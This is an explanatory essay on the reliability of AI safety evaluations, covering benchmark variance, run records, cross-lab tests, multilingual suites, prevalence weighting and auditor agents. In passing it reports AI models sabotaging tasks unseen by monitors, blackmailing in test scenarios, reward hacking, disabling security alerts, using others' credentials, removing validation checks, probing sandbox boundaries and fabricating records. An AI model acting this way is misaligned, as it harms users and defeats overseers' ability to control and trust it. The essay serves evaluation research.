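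Several companies may offer the same open model, each running it on its own servers. Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through 15 such providers, averaging four runs for each. According to The Decoder's reading of the chart, accuracy ranged from about 80 per cent to under 40 per cent.

Most of that range probably comes from failed requests rather than worse reasoning. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. Some providers rejected requests because of usage limits, and others returned blank or incomplete responses. In its normal benchmarking, Epoch AI almost always resolves such errors before publishing a score. The experiment is therefore a good measure of the variation a careless evaluator would see, but it overstates what a careful one would face.

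Some faults are harder to spot because the answers look normal. One provider never received the setting for how much reasoning gpt-oss should do, so the model performed equally well at all three levels. An evaluator who tested only one level would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Epoch AI also found that providers handled the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, which is a problem because demand for independent results is highest just after a release.

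In a safety test, the same errors can make a model look better. Suppose the medicines assistant helps with 20 of the 200 harmful requests, but the provider returns a blank for a quarter of all requests. A judge that checks only for harmful content will count the blanks as safe, so about 15 harmful answers remain and the failure rate drops from 10 to 7.5 per cent. In the legitimate half of the suite, blanks may count as refusals. The company should report how many requests failed for technical reasons and exclude them from both the failure rate and the refusal rate.

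Even with the same provider and fixed settings, including a temperature of 0, a model may not give the same answer twice. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. If a machine keeps only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Graphics chips split up a model's sums differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they are handling. When two words are almost equally likely to come next, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

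Epoch AI describes the effect of distributing a model differently across chips as measurable but small. It should hardly change a failure rate over hundreds of questions, but it can make one alarming transcript harder to recreate, especially if the transcript is from an agent, because one different command early on can lead to a different series of actions.

### When the model, judge or method changes

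A developer may update a model without changing the name customers use. If the university tests the assistant in March and again in June, it may be testing two different models. Using a dated version avoids this problem, but once the developer withdraws that version, nobody else can reproduce the result.

An update to the judge can look like a change in the assistant. The company's judge flags 8 per cent of answers when the true failure rate is 4 per cent. If a new version of the judge wrongly flags only 3 per cent of safe answers instead of 5, it will flag about 6 per cent of the same assistant's answers, and the company may think the assistant has improved. The company can check this by having the new judge mark the old answers. This takes little work because the assistant doesn't have to answer the questions again, but it is possible only if the company kept the old answers.

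Developers also change their own methods from one release to the next. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* concludes that only two of the SWE-bench Verified scores in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, those for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, are comparable with each other. The near-tie between three leading models in that system card could therefore hide real differences.

Some changes in method matter more than others because they can change the expected score as well as its precision. Anthropic has switched between averaging 5 and 10 trials on GPQA, which affects only precision. Between o1 and o3, OpenAI went from 64 attempts to 8 in its majority voting on AIME, a mathematics competition. In majority voting, only the model's most common answer is graded, so changing the number of attempts can change the expected score too.

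### What a run record must hold

A run record is a file that lets others see exactly what happened in a test. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) explain in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that agents need a fuller record than chatbots because the same model with the same prompt can act differently if its memory, its tools' responses or the other agents it works with have changed. They recommend recording all of these, along with the agent's permissions and a full trace of its actions.

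A commentary in SC Media asks whether an evaluator that discovers a misconfigured harness three months after a paid test could tell the customer if their runs were affected. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an environment run by the testing company Irregular could reach the public internet, although the model's instructions said it had no access. The name of a fictional target matched a real domain, and the model attacked the real site. A record that repeated the instructions would have been wrong, so the commentary calls for recording the network policy that was actually in effect.

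The table combines these recommendations with what a safety suite also needs, such as details of the judge.

| What to record | Entry for the medicines suite | What it helps to establish later |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, settings and system message | Dated version, temperature 0.7, full text of the message | Whether two teams tested the same assistant |
| Harness and tool versions | Harness 2.3, drug database of 1 May | Whether a bug found later affected the run |
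| Safeguards | Input filter on, output filter off | Whether the model declined or a filter blocked the answer |
| Actual network access and permissions | No internet, read-only database | Whether the model could have looked up answers |
| Starting state | Empty memory, saved copy of the database | Whether an agent began from the same point |
| Items, attempts and technical errors | 200 questions, five attempts each, seven errors | Whether missing answers changed the rate |
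| Judge | Version, instructions, pharmacists' labels | Whether a change in the rate came from the judge |
| Dates and full transcripts | 3–5 May, all 1,000 records | Whether somebody can mark the answers again |

The company may not be able to publish all of this because the transcripts would reveal its private questions, but it can still keep the complete record and show it to an auditor. Epoch AI goes further than many evaluators by publishing its task definitions for several benchmarks. It describes them as extremely close to the code it ran. That should be enough for most purposes, though a small difference in code can take a long time to find.

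### How often benchmarks supply the record

An early survey, *BetterBench* (Reuel and colleagues, 2024), checked 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices. It found that most of the benchmarks did not report statistical significance or make their results easy to replicate.

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks published between 2018 and 2026. It doesn't count run records, but it lists 137 of the 195 code repositories and 96 datasets as stale. Staleness is less serious for a fixed list of prompts, which may need no maintenance, than for a harness that depends on interfaces that providers keep changing. These counts don't show how many of the 137 repositories still run.

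Solanke also found that benchmarks use the same name for different measurements. A "safety score" can be the share of cases in which a model reveals no forbidden information, an average over a user's personal circumstances, or a weighted score for medical answers. Someone who tries to reproduce "the safety score" from a paper's summary could easily calculate the wrong thing. Solanke gives examples of these shared names but does not count how often they occur.

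"Attack success rate" has the same problem in agent security. Baek and colleagues note that it can refer to anything from a prohibited sentence to a real change in an outside system. They propose separating three outcomes: the attack changes the model's response, it changes what the agent plans or does, or it causes verifiable harm. If the medicines assistant writes "I will order 40 boxes" but has no access to the ordering system, only the response has changed.

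Baek and colleagues reviewed 22 studies that attacked agents and released at least some of their materials. They list all 22 as having released prompts or similar attack material, 20 as having released code, and only 8 as having released evaluation scripts or configurations. The true number that released scripts or configurations may be higher, because some studies could have included their scripts with the code. AgentDojo, for example, is a working test environment but isn't among the eight. The share of studies across the whole field that released them may well be lower, because the review included only studies that had released something. Baek and colleagues didn't try to run the materials.

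### Testing another developer's models

Moving a suite to another developer's models raises further problems, even if its documentation is complete. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results on the same day. Both have released many models since, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the difficulties the two companies ran into still apply.

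Anthropic tested OpenAI's models with a simple text-only scaffold that it had built for Claude. The models had to write their tool calls as ordinary text between special tags, although they normally use a separate mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6 per cent of all transcripts, often by announcing that they would use a tool and then ending their turn. Bowman and colleagues attribute these errors almost entirely to their own set-up. They also left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with the interface their tools supported best.

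An unsuitable harness can make a model look safer than it is. In SHADE-Arena, an agent has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without a monitoring model detecting the harmful one. The Claude models succeeded at subtle sabotage much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to how capable the models were in this harness, which discarded their hidden reasoning between turns. That may have especially reduced the performance of o3 and o4-mini, since they use such reasoning at every step.

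Tests can also be harder for the models they were designed around. One of OpenAI's tests replayed to Claude, word for word, conversations in which people had made particular OpenAI models break their instructions. The Claude models did slightly better than o3. OpenAI (2025) had expected this, because attacks developed against one model may miss another's weaknesses. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios had a similar bias, because its researchers had designed them around Claude's known problems. The researchers had to alter the scenarios for o3 and o4-mini, and say that the resulting blackmail rates of 9 and 1 per cent are not comparable with those of the other models.

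The automatic grader didn't transfer well either. On a set of jailbreak attempts, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower than OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the difference came from the grader. In one case, a landlord asked how to keep out families and disabled people without breaking the law. Opus 4 suggested lawful criteria to apply equally to every applicant, and the grader marked this as a failure. It made such mistakes on all the models, but more often on the Claude models, because it had trouble grading answers that redirected a request without bluntly refusing it.

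Even two tests from the same company gave different results. In Anthropic's long simulated conversations, o3 resisted misuse better than Claude Opus 4. When Anthropic used a different automated auditor to run many short conversations, o3 was no better than the Claude models. The second test therefore did not fully confirm o3's advantage, which may hold only for long conversations.

Neither company claims to have made a precise comparison. Bowman and colleagues suggest reading the blackmail results as proof that every model will do such things under some prompts. Most of these problems leave that conclusion intact, because it needs only one genuine example from each model. The same problems would invalidate a ranking, which requires the harness, scenarios and judge to be equally suitable for every model.

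### Translating a safety suite

Solanke's catalogue lists 165 of the 195 benchmarks as English-only, so people who want to test a model in another language often start with a translated benchmark. According to TecnoAndroid, safeguards may be weaker in a language that is rare in the training data, and the translation may blur a question or make it harder. Either problem raises the failure rate.

Zhang and colleagues, in the second of the two Stanford studies due at COLM, try to separate these causes. They extend item response theory so that the chance of a safe response is

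P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and α is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. The other terms are:

- θ, the model's general safety, and δ, how much safer or less safe it is in this language;
- β, the difficulty of the request in English;
- γ, the extra difficulty of the language for all models and requests;
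- τ, the extra difficulty of this particular request in this language.

Suppose a model has θ = 2 and a request has β = 0 and α = 1. In English, where the other terms are zero, the model responds safely 88 per cent of the time. If δ is −0.2, γ is 0.3 and τ is 1.5 in another language, the total falls to zero and the rate of safe responses falls to 50 per cent. Most of the drop comes from τ, so the tester should check the translation of that request before attributing the drop to the model.

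The scores alone can't separate γ from τ, because a language that is harder overall looks the same as one in which every request happens to be harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the 40 requests that behaved most similarly across languages as fixed points, and assumed that τ is close to zero for most requests. If a translator made every request slightly clumsier, the estimated effect of the language would probably include this.

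One study tested 61 configurations of models from five families on MultiJail, which has 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages, and collected about 1.9 million responses. In 22 configurations, the failure rate was highest in English. The Grok models, for example, failed on 22.0 per cent of requests in English and 12.3 per cent in Bengali. GPT models more often had their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese, as expected.

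The 22 configurations represent far fewer models, because most models appear at several temperature settings. They include all 16 Grok configurations, which are only four models at four settings each. The study is good evidence that safeguards don't always weaken outside English, but weak evidence about how often they strengthen.

A model may also appear safe in a language because it doesn't understand the request. OpenAI suspected this when Claude models resisted some attacks in rare languages during the 2025 exchange. Zhang and colleagues checked the Grok responses and found signs of incomprehension in 2.2 per cent of them. Correcting for this changed failure rates by less than a percentage point, so incomprehension doesn't explain the Grok result.

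To confirm their findings, Zhang and colleagues used XSafety, a different set of requests that shares only four of the ten languages. The general pattern held, with 22 configurations again least safe in English, this time out of 53. But the affected models changed considerably, as eight of the Grok configurations dropped out of this group and eight GPT configurations joined it. The researchers ran XSafety only once, so some of the changes may be noise.

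Translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in τ, although severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme values. A reviewer who checks average quality could therefore approve a translation that contains a few useless questions. Native speakers also found requests that were correctly translated but didn't fit the culture.

The judge may be less reliable outside English too. Its agreement with human raters, measured by kappa, was 0.80 to 0.83 across all ten languages, but about 0.96 in English. The raters used machine translation for most of the other languages, so their own misunderstandings may explain part of the difference. In 2025, Singapore's AI safety institute led a joint test with other national institutes in ten languages, using both human and model judges. They too found that the model judge's reliability varied by language, as did the strength of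 the safeguards.

MultiJail contains only harmful requests and counts refusals as safe, so it can't show whether a model refuses too many legitimate questions in Swahili. If the medicines company expands to Kenya, it will need to translate both halves of its suite. It should also have local pharmacists write some new questions, since the products on sale there differ.

### Safeguards that evaluators can't see

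In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that limited its help with building advanced AI models. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card as saying the safeguard would "limit effectiveness" on such requests, which it did without telling the user. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the mechanism as a switch to a less capable model.

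*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* objects that researchers could never know whether the safeguard had affected their request. A weak answer might mean that the model couldn't do better, or that the safeguard had held it back. The problem is especially serious for outsiders measuring how well a model can do AI research, since their test questions are the kind that could trigger the safeguard.

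Suppose Fable 5 can solve 80 per cent of an evaluator's research tasks and a weaker model can solve 50 per cent. If a safeguard silently switches to the weaker model on 40 of 100 tasks, the expected score is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50, or 68 per cent, which the evaluator would report as Fable 5's. Repeating the test, even at another laboratory, would give about the same figure because the same safeguard would apply.

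*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic reversed the policy within days, after accusations of "secret sabotage". The company said affected requests would now visibly switch to Opus 4.8, and developers using its API would get a reason for each refusal. According to Willison, Anthropic said a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses. It said a hidden safeguard could target requests more narrowly, which let it release the model sooner with few false alarms. Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off and apologised.

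This was a real drawback, but the visible version is much better for evaluation. In the example, the evaluator would know that only 60 answers came from Fable 5 and that 48 of them were correct. Fable 5's score on all 100 tasks must then lie between 48 and 88 per cent. This range is wide but accurate, while the earlier 68 per cent was a precise-looking score for a mixture of two models.

To narrow the range, the evaluator would need Anthropic to switch the safeguard off for the test, much as both companies relaxed some of their external filters for the 2025 exchange. Without that access, the evaluator should at least save the reason for every refusal. Anthropic could change which requests trigger the safeguard without renaming the model, and the saved reasons would help show whether a lower score next time came from a stricter filter or a weaker model.

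## Generic and use-specific tests when use is open-ended

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a program that reads handwritten prescriptions. It collects 10,000 prescriptions from its shops, trains the program on 8,000 and tests it on the other 2,000, of which the program misreads 3 per cent. As long as next month's prescriptions come from much the same doctors, the chain can expect the program to misread about 3 per cent of those too.

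This is the holdout method, which Yu and colleagues describe as the traditional way to build a benchmark. It relies on the developers knowing how the system will be used, so that they can draw the test items from that use. The error rate on the test then estimates the error rate in service.

The medicines company can't do this for its assistant as a whole, because the assistant is general-purpose. People who ask it about paracetamol also ask about tax forms and disputes with landlords, and other firms may build it into products that don't exist yet. Nobody can draw a random sample of all these uses, so the staff have to choose the test items themselves, which means guessing how people will use the assistant.

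### Failure rates and shares of use

If an assistant has n uses, the chance that a randomly chosen request ends in a failure is

risk = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ,

where s is a use's share of all requests and f is the failure rate in that use. A test suite can measure the failure rates. The shares depend on who deploys the assistant and who turns up to use it.

Here are two invented models with three uses.

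| Use | Share of requests | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine dosing questions | 90% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Combining several medicines | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| Possible overdoses | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| **Average with equal weights** | | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| **Average with real shares** | | 0.45% | 0.54% |

A suite with the same number of questions on each use would make B look nearly twice as safe as A. In deployment, however, B would fail on 54 requests in 10,000 and A on 45.

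A's lead depends on the shares staying close to these values. If routine questions fell from 90 to 85 per cent, with the other questions split in the same proportion, B would be slightly ahead. On a poisons helpline, where perhaps 10 per cent of questions are routine and 70 per cent concern possible overdoses, A would fail about twice as often as B.

A use missing from the suite causes a different problem. Suppose 1 per cent of requests concern medicines for pets, which the company left out of its definition. Depending on how A handles them, its overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 1.45 per cent. That range is eleven times as wide as the gap between the two models, and adding more questions about human medicines won't narrow it.

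Failures also differ in severity, so a fuller sum multiplies each term by the harm a typical failure of that kind causes. B becomes the safer model again if a failure on an overdose is more than 1.9 times as bad as a failure on anything else, and most people would put the ratio far higher.

So B is safer when all uses count equally, A is safer when uses are weighted by their real shares, and B is safer when the weights also include any sensible view of severity. All three calculations are correct. One model is certain to rank as safer, whatever the shares and severities, only when it does better in every use. Otherwise, a buyer needs the failure rate for each use, which the company can publish without knowing who the buyers will be.

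### Weighting failures by prevalence

Yu and colleagues propose a correction of this kind for published benchmarks:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark built on regulations and company policies, and the prevalence of each category of request comes from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Together they give an estimate of how often, per query, the model complies with a request in that category.

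Their worked example, for Claude 3 Haiku, contains an error. For violence and extremism they print a refusal rate of 0.806, a prevalence of 0.0079 and a result of about 0.0115, but (1 − 0.806) × 0.0079 is 0.0015. For sexual content they print 0.848, 0.0593 and 0.0012, but (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 is 0.0090.

Their appendix explains the mismatch. In its full list of models, 0.806 is Haiku's refusal rate for sexual content and 0.848 its rate for violence and extremism. The summary table swaps the refusal rates and the results between the two rows but leaves the prevalences where they belong. The corrected figures are these:

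| Category | Refusal rate | Share of queries | Non-refusals per 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 0.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.14% | 0.7 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.79% | 12 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 5.93% | 115 |

The swap matters because the main text attributes the high exposure to violence and extremism, when the figure belongs to sexual content. The general point still holds, because the estimated exposures differ by a factor of about a thousand even though the refusal rates are fairly similar, between 0.81 and 0.98.

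Weighting by prevalence preserves the ranking of models within a single category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but it can change the ranking on the total, contrary to what Yu and colleagues write. Claude 3 Opus has a lower average failure rate across the four categories than Llama 3 8B (14.9 per cent of prompts against 17.1 per cent), but after weighting, Opus's failures make up a larger share of all queries (2.0 per cent against 1.4 per cent).

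Sexual content causes this reversal. It makes up 86 per cent of the queries in the four categories, and Opus refuses a smaller share of sexual-content prompts than Llama does (0.688 against 0.802), although it refuses a larger share in the other three categories. Weighting failures by severity can reverse the order again. Opus is back ahead if a failure in each of the other categories counts for more than about 15 times as much as one on sexual content. Someone worried about extremists and someone running a homework app for children could reasonably disagree about whether those failures should count for that much more.

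A weaker point of the multiplication is its assumption that logged queries on a topic resemble the benchmark's prompts on that topic. AIR 2024 tests requests that laws and company policies forbid, but a logged query that counts as sexual content might be a request for a love scene in a novel. If only a tenth of those queries resembled the test prompts, and Haiku handled the others acceptably, its estimate for sexual content would drop from 115 to about 12 per 10,000, about the same as its estimate for violence and extremism. The estimate can also be too low if real users have found phrasings that the benchmark's writers never thought of.

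Yu and colleagues acknowledge that data such as WildChat have sampling bias, and they present the exercise as an illustration. A deployer with its own logs can avoid the assumption for common topics by sampling queries from each one and having people mark the answers. Rare topics may have too few queries for this, in which case the benchmark's failure rate is the best available substitute.

Their suggestion to treat benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in deployment, and to add a safety margin as engineers do, seems mistaken. A benchmark made up entirely of forbidden requests will usually have a much higher failure rate than ordinary traffic. They calculate that Haiku's 15 per cent failure rate for violence and extremism corresponds to failures on 0.12 per cent of queries. A safety margin makes sense when added to the 0.12 per cent, where it can allow for errors in the estimated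 prevalence of such requests and for requests unlike those in the test.

To bring in severity, they estimate what copyright failures might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users, using five factors for GPT-4 Turbo:

- a failure rate of 0.6 per cent on copyright requests under jailbreak prompts;
- a 1 per cent share of queries that use jailbreak patterns, as a stand-in for the unknown share that also concern copyright;
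- a 0.2 per cent chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, from the ratio of US lawsuits to takedown notices;
- about 3.65 million queries a year;
- damages of $31,591 per case.

They round each factor to a power of ten and get roughly $10,000 a year. The unrounded factors give about $14,000. However, the formula requires the average award, and $31,591 is the middle of the awards on a logarithmic scale, which is much lower than the average when a few awards are enormous. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the average is about 13 times higher than $31,591, and the expected cost is near $180,000 a year.

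That large change comes from one choice about severity, with no change in the model. The calculation is still useful for deciding which factors deserve more research. Here, the share of copyright requests and the chance of a lawsuit deserve it more than the failure rate, which HarmBench measured directly. The share of copyright requests is a stand-in, and the chance of a lawsuit is based on a different kind of infringement.

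### A test built for one use

Yu and colleagues also built a small use-specific test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. They chose one country and age group because the risks vary between populations. They took the prevalence of each problem from survey data and its severity from clinical action levels, which experts converted to weights. In some prompts the teenager states the problem openly, while in others it comes out indirectly, through role-play or over several messages.

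Because its use is fixed, the test can define failure in more detail than a general benchmark could. It marks answers on five aspects of counselling skill, such as whether the response builds trust. The marking is a weak point, though. A language model did the marking, and its marks matched an expert's exactly on 77 per cent of 30 sampled items. Most disagreements arose when the expert inferred a meaning that the words did not state, as a reader must when a teenager discloses something indirectly.

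For conversations about suicide attempts that led to injury, two models fell below the standard equally often.

| Model | Platform share | Below standard | Monthly conversations | Potential-harm burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | 59% | 12.5% | 46,200 | 15,900 |
| gemini-3.6-flash | 10% | 9.7% | 14,000 | 7,700 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 3% | 12.5% | 2,300 | 1,200 |

The burden is the estimated number of conversations multiplied by the severity of the problem and the shortfall in the answers. Yu and colleagues report that it is about 14 times higher for gpt-5.6-sol than for claude-sonnet-5. Nearly all of the difference comes from the number of users. The burden per conversation is about 0.34 for gpt-5.6-sol and 0.52 for claude-sonnet-5, so gpt-5.6-sol does less potential harm each time a teenager uses it.

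Which number is right depends on who is asking. A health agency with the time to work with one company should start with the one that reaches the most teenagers. A school choosing a chatbot should ignore platform share altogether and compare the figures per conversation. (The Gemini row also needs checking. Conversations should rise in proportion to platform share, and a 10 per cent share would give about 7,800 of them, not 14,000.)

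### How generic suites fix a use

A suite that claims to apply to any use still contains particular items in particular proportions, whether or not its designers mention those proportions. Some designers are explicit about what their suite covers. MLCommons, a consortium that runs shared benchmarks for the computing industry, released version 0.5 of its AI Safety Benchmark in 2024 for a single stated use, an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. It specified three personas (typical, malicious and vulnerable users) and a list of hazards, only some of which had tests.

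Its successor, AILuminate, still tests general assistants and sorts prompts into twelve hazard categories. It gives each system one of five grades, from poor to excellent, based largely on how its failures compare with those of reference systems. Developers can't see part of the prompt set. Stating the intended use makes the results easier to interpret, because a hospital can see that the test doesn't represent its discharge nurses. But the hospital can't easily use the grade to calculate risk, because a comparison with reference systems doesn't show how many unsafe answers to expect in a thousand.

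*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines five existing benchmarks to cover six risks: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. The suite is based on developers' acceptable-use policies, so it reflects prohibited uses more than how people actually use models.

Neither pooling all the items nor averaging the five benchmarks equally would base the weights on evidence about use. BBQ, the bias test with unanswerable questions, has 58,492 items, while SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful requests, has 100. A pooled score would be 59 per cent BBQ and 0.1 per cent SimpleSafetyTests, while an equal average would give one SimpleSafetyTests prompt as much weight as 585 BBQ questions.

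The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the test items itself, keeps them private, and gives each benchmark its own metric. For chemical weapons, the metric is the chance that a jailbreak works in one attempt. For reward hacking, it is the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

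Reporting results separately is sensible for a generic suite, since readers can ignore the ones that don't apply. However, coverage is uneven, with 54 models tested on chemical misuse and 20 on reward hacking. The metrics also don't all use the same number of attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed hidden instructions 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks, which isn't comparable to a rate for one attempt.

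Even a single benchmark in the tracker assumes shares of use, because an average over 25 scenarios gives each one a weight of 4 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, which could mean occasional cheating in every scenario or constant cheating in one and almost none in the others. In the second case, a firm whose work resembled that one scenario would see far more cheating than the average. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, so its rate in any one scenario can't be higher than 20 per cent.

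### The dispute over model-level safety

In their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on context that the model doesn't have. For example, a model receives the same request whether a persuasive email is meant for marketing or as the first step in a fraud. They conclude that most defences against misuse have to sit outside the model, for instance in email systems that filter out fraudulent messages.

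The medicines suite has the same difficulty. A nurse and someone who wants to poison a relative may both ask which painkillers are unsafe with a blood thinner. If their messages are identical, a model that answers with probability p will help the poisoner with probability p and refuse the nurse with probability 1 − p, so the two failure rates add up to 1. Safety training cannot lower both, but a login that only hospital staff can use might.

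Even behaviour that looks like a fault can suit some uses. In the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time in tests of false statements, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses w points and a refusal scores 0. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds w/(1 + w). For a pub quiz, w might be 1, and the model should answer whenever it is more than half sure. For a child's medicine dose, w might be 99, and the model should decline unless it is more than 99 per cent sure. A generic score has to apply one value of w to all uses.

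One argument for generic tests is that some people have to choose a model before anyone has tested it for their purpose. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told reporters that someone who hosts an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) wants to know that it has "reasonable alignment built in". That person gets the model without the developer's filters or account checks, and the developer can't add them later, so there may be no defences outside the model.

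Some differences between models are also too large for the mix of uses to explain easily. iAfrica gives a reward-hacking rate of 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.8 per cent for Astra. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed against hidden instructions 94.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks. A particular firm's tasks could in principle reverse one of these gaps, but a buyer who knew nothing else would be foolish to expect that.

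Shared tests also stop developers from choosing only the tests that suit them. Kaiyom and colleagues looked for published results for 24 prominent models on their five benchmarks and found a full evaluation of the current model for only 17 of the 120 combinations. They also cite a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers had used 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024. If every developer tests its own idea of the intended use, buyers can't compare the results, and outsiders can't tell whether the developer picked an easy use. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists independent checks on companies' safety claims among the main benefits of outside evaluation.

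Short deadlines also favour generic tests. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers say they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. That is enough time to run an existing suite, but not to interview nurses, write 200 questions about hospital discharge and have pharmacists agree on the answers.

Use-specific tests also have a statistical drawback. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds more sources of variance at each step. A test of the whole hospital system is closer to what patients will encounter, but a change in its result could come from the drug database, the nurses' habits or the model. In the same report, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that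 studies loss of control, says it is very hard to make results informative outside the specific settings tested. This problem almost always affects generic tests, and it affects narrow tests whenever the deployer changes the setting.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger for misuse than for misconduct by the model. Whether an answer about blood thinners is harmful depends on who is asking and why. That context matters little when an agent invents records to hide a mistake, because doing so is wrong in nearly every job. A generic reward-hacking score can therefore support fairly broad comparisons between models, but a generic score for harmful answers is hard to interpret without a description of the users.

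Neither kind of test supports the claim that a model is safe. The medicines company could defend the claim that one model cheats less often than another on these 25 tasks, and a hospital could defend the claim that an assistant, used with the hospital's database and nurses, gave 3 unsafe answers to 500 real questions. Gray Swan offers both kinds of test. Besides the tracker, it advertises evaluations for regulated fields "where standard benchmarks don't apply" in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*.

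The page also advertises services to the developers whose models the tracker ranks, and Gray Swan is releasing 12 new benchmarks made with Nvidia. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's poor result on hidden instructions is some evidence of that, but the private test items make it hard for anyone else to check.

### Scenarios, replay and auditor agents

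OpenAI accepts that it can't test a model in every situation the model might encounter, and describes three ways to cover more of them. Each can supply a different part of the risk sum.

The most familiar kind of test is a fixed set of scenarios, which OpenAI calls static evals. When its staff identify a failure, they often write tasks that could provoke it and run them on each new model. These tests measure how often a model fails in a known kind of situation, and repeating them shows whether a problem has come back. But someone has to think of the situation first, and some are hard to anticipate. For example, OpenAI describes an agent that disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack and it counted the alerts as messages.

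OpenAI found such cases by monitoring real work inside the company. However, the monitors can miss misconduct, and when a safeguard blocks an action, OpenAI can't see what the model would have done next. Most of OpenAI's staff are researchers and engineers, so their requests provide little evidence of how the model will treat a teenager or a pharmacist.

Replay turns real work into a repeatable test by having different models continue the same de-identified conversations. For agents, another language model simulates the tools using a snapshot of the code and a record of the original tool calls, so the new agent can take steps that the old one didn't. Inconsistencies in the simulation can reveal to the agent that the setting is artificial.

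Replay handles unknown shares of use better than any other method, because a random sample of conversations contains the uses in their real proportions. The medicines company could estimate risk by replaying 10,000 conversations from last month, without listing the uses. It would still need customers' permission to use their conversations and a judge to grade the answers.

The shares, however, come from last month's use of the old assistant. If the new assistant can read photographs of prescriptions, people will start sending them, but the stored conversations contain none. Because the stored conversations are a random sample, they will also usually miss rare harms such as a planned poisoning.

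A replay that starts mid-conversation also doesn't test what the new assistant would have done earlier. Suppose a father asked about paracetamol, the old assistant asked for the child's weight, and the replay begins after his reply. The new assistant gives the right dose, but the company doesn't learn whether it would have asked for the weight. To find out, the staff would have to replay from the father's first message and have a person or another model play the father from then on, which makes the test less realistic.

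Only a company with many users can do any of this. A new developer has no conversations to replay, and an outside evaluator has to ask for them. Developers of open-weight models may never see how people use their models.

OpenAI uses auditor agents to look for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. It gives them a lot of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave. An auditor can change the task or the environment, watch what the model does and adjust its next attempt. These searches have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that blocked them, tried to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data, and made up replacement records without telling the user.

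An auditor's finding proves that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens, since the auditor deliberately created the conditions for it. Counting findings is also a poor way to compare models, because a model with ten findings may be worse than a model with five, or the auditor may have spent twice as long testing it.

A clean search is harder still to interpret, because it may mean a sound model or a weak auditor. One remedy is to train copies of the model with known faults and see how many the auditor finds. If it finds 16 out of 20, it has a detection rate of about 80 per cent. Suppose the company had thought there was a 30 per cent chance of a serious fault. After a clean search, that chance falls to

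(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.08,

or 8 per cent. That is a real reduction, but it holds only if natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, and they are probably harder.

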